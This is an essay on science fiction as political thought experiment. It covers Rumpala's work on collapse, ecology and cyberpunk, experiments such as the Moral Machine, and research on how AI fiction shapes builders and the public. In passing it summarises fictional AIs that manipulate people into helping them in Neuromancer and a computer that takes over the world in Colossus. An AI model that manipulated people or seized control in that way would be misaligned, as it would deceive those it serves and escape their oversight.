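Viewers of the same film responded differently depending on what they already knew and cared about, and whether there was a group to join. The plot can still make some responses more likely than others. *The Terminator* ends with the heroine driving towards a war she expects to come, which leaves a viewer little to do except prepare. In *Terminator 2* (1991), the characters destroy the research that would lead to Skynet, so a viewer at least sees people stop a dangerous project. Many people still watched the sequel mainly for action scenes such as the motorcycle chase.

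*The Matrix*, in which machines keep humans in pods and feed them a simulated world, has been interpreted and used in equally varied ways. *When Reality Turns Science-Fictional* (2026) reads it as a film about the necessity of hope, in which any reality is an ideological construct that people can tear down. That reading comes close to empowerment. New Lines Magazine's *The Rise and Fall of Cyberpunk* describes how corporations appropriated the look of a genre that had once attacked them. That appropriation is closer to habituation.

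Antifeminist and far-right groups adopted the red pill from *The Matrix*, which the hero swallows to see the truth, as a name for their own conversions. Their members think about their situation and act on it, so by Rumpala's two criteria they belong under empowerment, which he also calls emancipation. His table classifies people by how much they think and act, but not by what they think or what they are acting for.

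### What survivors can still do

Most of these stories begin after the disaster, when the survivors must manage without the old institutions. In the last part of the article, Rumpala asks which powers to act remain and who has them now.

In Philip K. Dick's *Dr. Bloodmoney* (1965), a nuclear war overturns the social order. A young disabled man, once looked down on, becomes highly respected because he can repair things, and repairers are now the most valuable people in the world. Others lose everything that made their old positions worth having. In Sean McMullen's *Souls in the Great Machine* (1999), set long after a catastrophe, the rulers of a society without electronics build a computer out of convicts and slaves working abacuses. The society regains its ability to calculate by taking away the freedom of the people who do the sums, so a theorist needs to ask whose power to act has grown.

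Knowledge raises a similar difficulty. In Walter M. Miller's *A Canticle for Leibowitz*, monks preserve scraps of science through a new dark age, and later generations eventually recover enough of it to fight another nuclear war. In Cormac McCarthy's *The Road* (2006), people live on whatever supplies they can find, and Rumpala quotes a critic who says that morality has been reduced to not eating other people.

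Rumpala thinks the hard part is moving from individual survival to collective projects, and from finding the next meal to planning years ahead. He admits that the stories seldom get that far. François-Ronan Dubois observed that the action television series value is almost always personal, individual and marginal, and Rumpala extends the remark to the genre. He also concedes that it is easier to imagine total destruction than the rebuilding of an economy. The geographer Alain Musset goes further and sees in these stories an admission of political incapacity, because people who cannot imagine changing the world themselves rely on a catastrophe to clear it for them.

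The lone hero raises a different problem of selection, because a theorist who picks only the hopeful books will get a flattering picture of the genre. In *Fascisme et science-fiction*, Santesso (2019) uses the near-fascist heroes that science fiction inherited from the pulp magazines as evidence against the many recent critics who think the genre is "naturally" progressive. Jordan S. Carroll, who wrote a book on science fiction and the far right, describes the genre as a continuing struggle between ideological tendencies in an interview for Science Fiction Ruminations' *Exploration Log 7* (2025). Carroll's example is James H. Madole, an early American neo-Nazi leader who started out in science-fiction fandom and took from it the image of a scientific elite destined to rule the world. According to New Humanist's *Unpicking the relationship between science fiction and the alt-right*, Carroll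 finds similar elites in Robert Heinlein and A. E. van Vogt.

The same thing can happen within one book. Rumpala cites David Brin's *The Postman* (1985), whose hero puts on an old postal uniform, mainly to get food and shelter, and begins to carry letters between isolated towns. The towns regain some hope and reconnect with one another, which makes the novel among the genre's best examples of collective power. But Brin settles the war against a brutal survivalist militia with a duel between two artificially enhanced soldiers, so a reader who considers only the mail service misses that one of these soldiers saves it.

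Studying the functions of science fiction avoids some of these difficulties. A single book like *On the Beach*, even an unusual one, is enough to show that a story could serve as a warning. But habituation depends on people seeing the same images repeatedly, so there Rumpala needs to know how often those images appear, both in what studios release and in what people actually watch. He can also list the genre's functions without assuming that it is progressive, and his worry about strong states suggests that he doesn't assume this. Santesso's argument is a stronger objection to the word "emancipation", because Madole, too, drew ideas and energy from science fiction.

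### Ecology and cyberpunk

Rumpala's two books apply the method to narrower subjects. *Hors des décombres du monde* (2018) deals with ecology, and À vivre reports that he treats the stories it discusses as exercises in "applied political theory". He asks whether a species that can destroy the planet can also preserve it. He gathers six "lines of flight" in answer, using the philosopher Gilles Deleuze's term for the ways a society escapes its own order.

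Three of them mostly require people to live with less. In technological abstention, people use only the techniques they strictly need. Self-managed frugality is a libertarian and co-operative way of life, like the one in Le Guin's *The Dispossessed*. Arcadian secession is an autonomous society that gives up growth. Automated abundance instead solves the energy problem with technology, much as the Culture does. The remaining two are authoritarian conservationism and a natural spirituality that connects all living beings.

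People can argue about these without knowing how common each one is, and the authoritarian one is a useful reminder that a society could lose its freedoms while saving its forests. According to the magazine, Rumpala also remarked that happy endings have become rarer, but this is another claim about frequency, and only a closed list of works could support it.

*Cyberpunk's Not Dead* (2021) examines the science fiction of the 1980s about computers, corporations and urban decay. Houlmont and Dozo identify three themes in the book: a deep divide between the poor and the rich who move into orbit, electronic additions to the body, and a virtual space that people enter by computer. In *Entre désenchantement et problématisation* (2021), Rumpala calls a world dystopian if living conditions get worse for most people, and finds that cyberpunk largely fits this definition. He values cyberpunk because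 it ties new machines to an emerging "technocapitalism", which lets readers see who profits from them.

Selection is less of a problem with cyberpunk, because its founders were a small group. Rumpala's 2022 Italian article, *Dall'esuberanza tecnica al disincanto*, names eight principal writers, including William Gibson, Bruce Sterling and Pat Cadigan, and draws on the major books and the texts surrounding them. Another scholar could read most of this material in a year and check Rumpala's claims.

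Rumpala finds that in cyberpunk anyone with the equipment can carry out surveillance, whereas Orwell gave that power to the state. One entertainment company, for example, watches over its own star with a tiny armed helicopter. Lauren Beukes's *Moxyland* (2008) also takes up the question about citizenship that Gibson's disconnected thief raised. In her city, people need a phone for food, housing and permission to enter certain places. The police can use the phone to give them electric shocks, and anyone who loses the connection ends up on the margins of society.

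Characters in these novels get their power to act mostly from *détournement*, using a technology for something its makers never intended. As Gibson puts it, "the street finds its own uses for things". In his *Mona Lisa Overdrive* (1988), a squatter defends his home against better-armed attackers with robots he has built from scrap. Rumpala says that technology does not liberate such people and only helps them stay in a dangerous game. Companies also repurpose technology. In George Alec Effinger's *When Gravity Fails* (1987), industry takes over devices that doctors had used to treat severe neurological disorders and sells them for quite different purposes.

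*Neuromancer* also tells a much quieter story about powerful machines than *The Terminator* does. Its artificial intelligences manipulate people into helping them, and by the end they exist in a form their designers probably could not have imagined. A hired thief does much of the work, and he is very good at using technology in ways its owners never intended. He suspects that the authorities leave his lawless district alone on purpose, because new technologies need somewhere to develop without rules. If he is right, his freedom to experiment also benefits the companies he steals from.

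## What experiments and studies of influence can add

A reader of the Culture novels can work out what might follow from a technology, but cannot tell how people would behave once they had it. Reading a story also reveals little about how it affects other people. Rumpala sorted stories of collapse by how much they make audiences think and act, but he judged this from the books and films without testing audiences. Researchers in psychology, sociology and communication have gathered some evidence on both questions.

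### Experiments on technologies that do not exist yet

In *The Science Fiction Science Method*, published in *Nature*, Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) propose simulating future technologies and recording how people respond to them. They do not cite Rumpala, though they too describe science-fiction writers as creating elaborate thought experiments. They start from a dilemma that David Collingridge set out in 1980. A government can steer a technology most easily while it is new, but nobody knows then what it will do. By the time people find out, habits and institutions have grown up around it. Rahwan and colleagues would have liked someone to test a mock version of social media before people began using the real thing.

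The experimenters choose a technology that seems within reach and build a simulation of it. They then randomly assign participants to versions that differ in controlled ways, and record what people do as well as what they say. The simplest simulation is a written description. Others use pictures, mock apps or virtual reality, and the most elaborate put people in a whole artificial environment, such as a desert station where crews live as if they were on Mars. If a robot isn't capable enough yet, a hidden experimenter can watch through a camera and make its decisions.

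Rahwan and colleagues' main example is the driverless car. In online surveys they published in 2016, participants imagined a car that had to kill either its passenger or a group of pedestrians. In one survey, 76% thought it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to buy a driverless car. The median was 59 for an unregulated car, but 21 if the government required it to sacrifice its passengers to save more lives. A novelist could easily have guessed that people would want others to buy the self-sacrificing car, but not how much less willing they would be to buy one themselves.

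The same researchers then helped to build the Moral Machine, a website where visitors choose from pairs of pictures whom the car should spare. The site varied features such as the number and age of the people independently, so the researchers could measure how much each one affected the decisions. They collected over 40 million decisions from around the world and found clear differences between cultures. Visitors generally preferred to spare the young over the old, but a German ethics commission had already ruled out any distinction by age in 2017. Even a study this large can't establish whether a government ought to do what people prefer.

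Other research examines how people cooperate with machines. In a game called the prisoner's dilemma, two players do well if they both cooperate, but each can do better by cheating a partner who cooperates. Rahwan and colleagues report that people cooperate less with a benevolent machine than with another person because they consider it acceptable to exploit a machine. In nine experiments that Jurgis Karpus and colleagues published in 2021, participants expected the machine to be as cooperative as a human but still took advantage of it more. Readers of Banks tend to worry about humans at the mercy of kind machines, and few ask how humans would treat the machines.

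Rahwan and colleagues admit that such experiments could mislead. People often wrongly predict their own feelings, even in situations they know well. Researchers may also simulate the wrong technology. Twenty years ago, surveys asked people how they felt about improving their minds with nanotechnology, which then developed in other directions. Society can change too, as when the Covid-19 pandemic made people more willing to accept robots as carers. The 2016 surveys on driverless cars asked about buying one, but by 2024 Waymo was running driverless taxis in San Francisco, where passengers do not choose the car's software.

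Science fiction can also influence participants in the experiment. If the description of a future world leaves gaps, some participants will fill them in from novels and films they know. Experimenters can prevent this by adding detail, but then participants respond to the future the experimenters imagined. The experimenters decide what that world contains, as a novelist would, but they do not decide how the participants behave in it.

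### Would people let machines run their common affairs?

Banks's ballot on aircraft noise gave a theorist an arrangement to examine, a conflict over who supplies the voters' information, and the concept of a well-behaved administrator whom nobody can replace. Films about governing machines seldom offer this much. In Michaud's corpus, the computer in *Alphaville* (1965) forbids love and polices language, and the one in *Colossus* (1970) takes over the world to abolish hunger and war. Neither computer waits for people's consent, so we learn little from these films about whether people would give it.

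An experimenter could bring the ballot into a laboratory. Suppose groups of twenty people play the residents of a district, where each flight earns money for some of them and costs others money, with the losses standing for lost sleep. An official runs the timetable in half the groups and a machine runs it in the rest. In half of each set, a majority can dismiss the administrator. The experimenter then counts how often players check the administrator's forecasts, and asks how much they would pay to keep the right to dismiss the administrator. If players would pay much less when a machine was in charge, the experiment would show something about acceptance that reading Banks could not. However, the experimenter might never have thought of selling that right without reading about an administrator nobody could dismiss.

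Existing experiments answer parts of the question. Rahwan and colleagues report that people obey robot bosses, and warn that this creates moral hazards. But Zoe Purcell and Bonnefon found in 2023 that people resist letting a machine score their moral character, partly because they think their own character is too unusual for a machine to judge fairly. These findings and the games suggest that people might obey a machine, resent its judgement and cheat it when they can. People do all of these things with human officials too, so an experiment needs a comparison group with a human in charge. It also has to specify which of these behaviours counts as acceptance, whereas a novelist can leave that vague.

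Neither an experiment nor a novel can establish what would happen over several decades. Suppose a town lets a machine draw up its flight timetable and is happy with the result. Thirty years later, the officials who knew how to do the job have retired, nobody has trained replacements, and most voters can't remember any other system. They still have the right to stop using the machine, but they could hardly exercise that right. An experiment can't reproduce these changes, because its participants go home after an hour and their institutions are still intact. A novelist can describe all thirty years, but has to make up what happens in them.

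Rahwan and colleagues exclude such cases themselves. Their example is Ada Palmer's novel *Too Like the Lightning* (2016), where free supersonic flying cars have led to the collapse of nation states. An experiment can't last for generations, and participants can't realistically imagine a world where everything has changed. They therefore recommend studying technologies that have moderate effects and exist at least as a small prototype, and they advise researchers to break artificial intelligence down into narrow applications. This advice is sensible, but it rules out most of what interests Rumpala. For large social changes, they also suggest computer simulations. The programmer must still choose the rules the simulated people follow, but other researchers can change a rule and run the simulation again.

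### Fiction among the people who build AI

The discussion so far has treated fiction only as a source of ideas. But people who build technologies also read and watch it, and it may affect what they build. Kyrou (2018), in *Les imaginaires de l’intelligence artificielle*, argued that science fiction was a powerful driver of invention in Silicon Valley. His examples also show how hard it is to prove influence.

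In January 2016 Andy Rubin, the founder of Android, posted on Twitter to mark the "birth" of Roy Batty, an android in the film *Blade Runner*. Batty is a Nexus 6, and Google sold a range of phones called Nexus. Kyrou writes that it was as if the phones were first steps towards the androids. Rubin's message shows that he knew the film and enjoyed the connection, but not that the film changed how any phone worked.

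Elon Musk's company Neuralink is a better case, since the "neural lace" that Musk said he wanted to put in people's brains takes its name from the Culture novels. Musk argued that without such a device people would become like pets to much cleverer machines. The borrowing of the name is documented, but the source of this fear is open to interpretation. Banks had also compared the Culture's humans to pets, while Kyrou connects Musk's remark with *The Matrix*.

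Kyrou thinks that such men take clichés from films and miss the subtleties of the literature. Other critics make a similar complaint about billionaires who admire Banks. Kyrou enjoys the fact that a science-fiction writer, Kim Stanley Robinson, was one of the sharpest critics of Musk's 2016 plan to settle Mars. Robinson compared the plan to a 1920s story about a boy who builds a moon rocket in his backyard.

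Michaud claims more broadly that science fiction drives innovation in artificial intelligence. He suggests that some viewers remember a story's useful machine and treat the disaster as a plot device, while others remember mainly the disaster and turn against the technology. This is plausible, but he did not interview engineers and admits that he cannot say how many viewers belong to each group. Much of his evidence consists of resemblances between fiction and real technology. Isaac Asimov described a machine that turned speech into text in 1953, and Fritz Leiber imagined "wordmills" that write novels in 1961. But research on automatic transcription also began in the 1950s, and people who had to type up meeting minutes could have wanted such a machine without reading Asimov. To establish influence, a historian would need evidence such as an engineer citing a story as the reason for a design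 decision.

### Effects on the public

Many scientists and commentators think that science fiction makes the public afraid of technology. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of artificial intelligence, has struggled with the film *The Terminator*. The institute's Emilia Javorsky recalls in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that every early article about its work "had a Terminator in it".

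Older British research by Emma Hughes and Jenny Kitzinger, which Michaud summarises, counts against the idea that science fiction simply makes people fear a technology. About 26% of press articles on nanotechnology referred to science fiction, compared with only 9% of those on genetically modified crops. Yet participants in their 20 focus groups and 45 interviews worried less about nanotechnology than about the crops, and those who were afraid pointed to real events such as health scandals. Kitzinger later argued that blaming fiction gives scientists an excuse to dismiss public concerns. Pintér (2026), in *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása*, reviews the research on artificial intelligence and robots and concludes that the effect on lay people depends heavily on context. For example, in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, an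 American panel survey, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues found that watching science fiction was associated with changes in support for artificial intelligence only under some conditions. It is also hard to separate the effects of films from existing differences between viewers and non-viewers in surveys like this.

Random assignment removes that difficulty. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with over 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about artificial intelligence as a catastrophic threat, and others read about its present harms or its benefits. Even after reading about catastrophe, people remained very concerned about present problems such as discrimination and misinformation. This is good evidence against the common worry that stories of doom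 distract people from such problems, although a film is much longer than a headline and might affect them differently.

*The As-If Machine* (2026) describes an experiment with something closer to fiction, stories that people write with an artificial intelligence about their own lives under some future policy. In a study of 1,007 Americans, the researchers randomly assigned 333 to write such a story, in which they had to wait 14 months to see a specialist because the government had cut grants for medical training. Another 331 read a ready-made story about a girl cured of cancer, and the rest did an unrelated interactive task. The personal stories made distant risks feel closer. The subject was science funding, so the result shows that a story can affect its audience but not what effect *The Terminator* has had.

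Fiction may matter more for what people can imagine than for what they believe. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest, half before ChatGPT's release and half after. They asked each student to imagine a very good and a very bad future with artificial intelligence, however unlikely, and asked separately what the student expected to happen. The students imagined bad futures easily, often as scenes from *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*, but their good futures were mostly vague or modest, with robots that cook and wash the dishes. One student said *The Terminator* had influenced them even though they hadn't seen it. Fifty students brought up science fiction without prompting, including seven of the eight who said it had not influenced them.

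Few of the students thought the films were realistic. Vicsek and Pinter therefore describe an "imagination gap", in which people lack ready-made stories of good futures even if they don't believe the bad ones. They add that people may dismiss a real danger because it sounds like a film. Sixty students from one city can't show how common this is, and disasters may simply be easier to describe than contentment. The later group relied less on films and more on their own experience of chatbots. But Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues (2025), in *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments*, found that using a chatbot did not necessarily change how people felt about artificial intelligence in general, so films may keep much of their influence on those general feelings.

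### Rival fictions

This evidence complicates Rumpala's case. He wants readers to take a premise from a story and reason about it, but popular stories have already affected which premises come to mind. Someone thinking about government by machines will probably start by imagining a tyrant or a servant, and may reason well without considering any other possibility. The thought experiment is therefore not neutral, and a theorist who publishes one may add to the expectations it was meant to examine.

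The natural remedy is to compare many rival fictions, as Kyrou also recommends when he calls for "counter-fictions". His best example is the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge. In *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), most of humanity has vanished, and the characters disagree about why. One thinks people rose to a higher state, while another thinks civilisation collapsed under its own weight. In a 1993 essay, Vinge presented the coming of superhuman intelligence much more as a fact, which leaves readers mostly with one explanation to weigh instead of the novel's several.

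Levent (2025), in *Stories for the Future 2024*, reports on a Stanford workshop that tried to produce alternatives to familiar stories about artificial intelligence. Eleven filmmakers and researchers turned research papers into scenes that had to include AI, but they could not portray it as a threat or raise the question of whether it was a person. This rule excludes the familiar plots, but it makes the collection no more balanced than one consisting entirely of stories about threats.

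Comparison also works better for scholars than for the public. Rumpala can compare dozens of novels, while most of the students in Budapest could name only one or two titles. Even a large set of competing stories may share an assumption. *Alphaville*, *Colossus* and the Culture novels differ on whether the machine is kind, but they all put a single very capable machine in charge of a place. The mathematician and politician Cédric Villani included a quite different story in his 2018 report on artificial intelligence for the French government, which Kyrou discusses. In it, a robot pizza seller advises a woman against a spicy pizza because of her haemorrhoids, and her insurance will cost 30% more if she insists.
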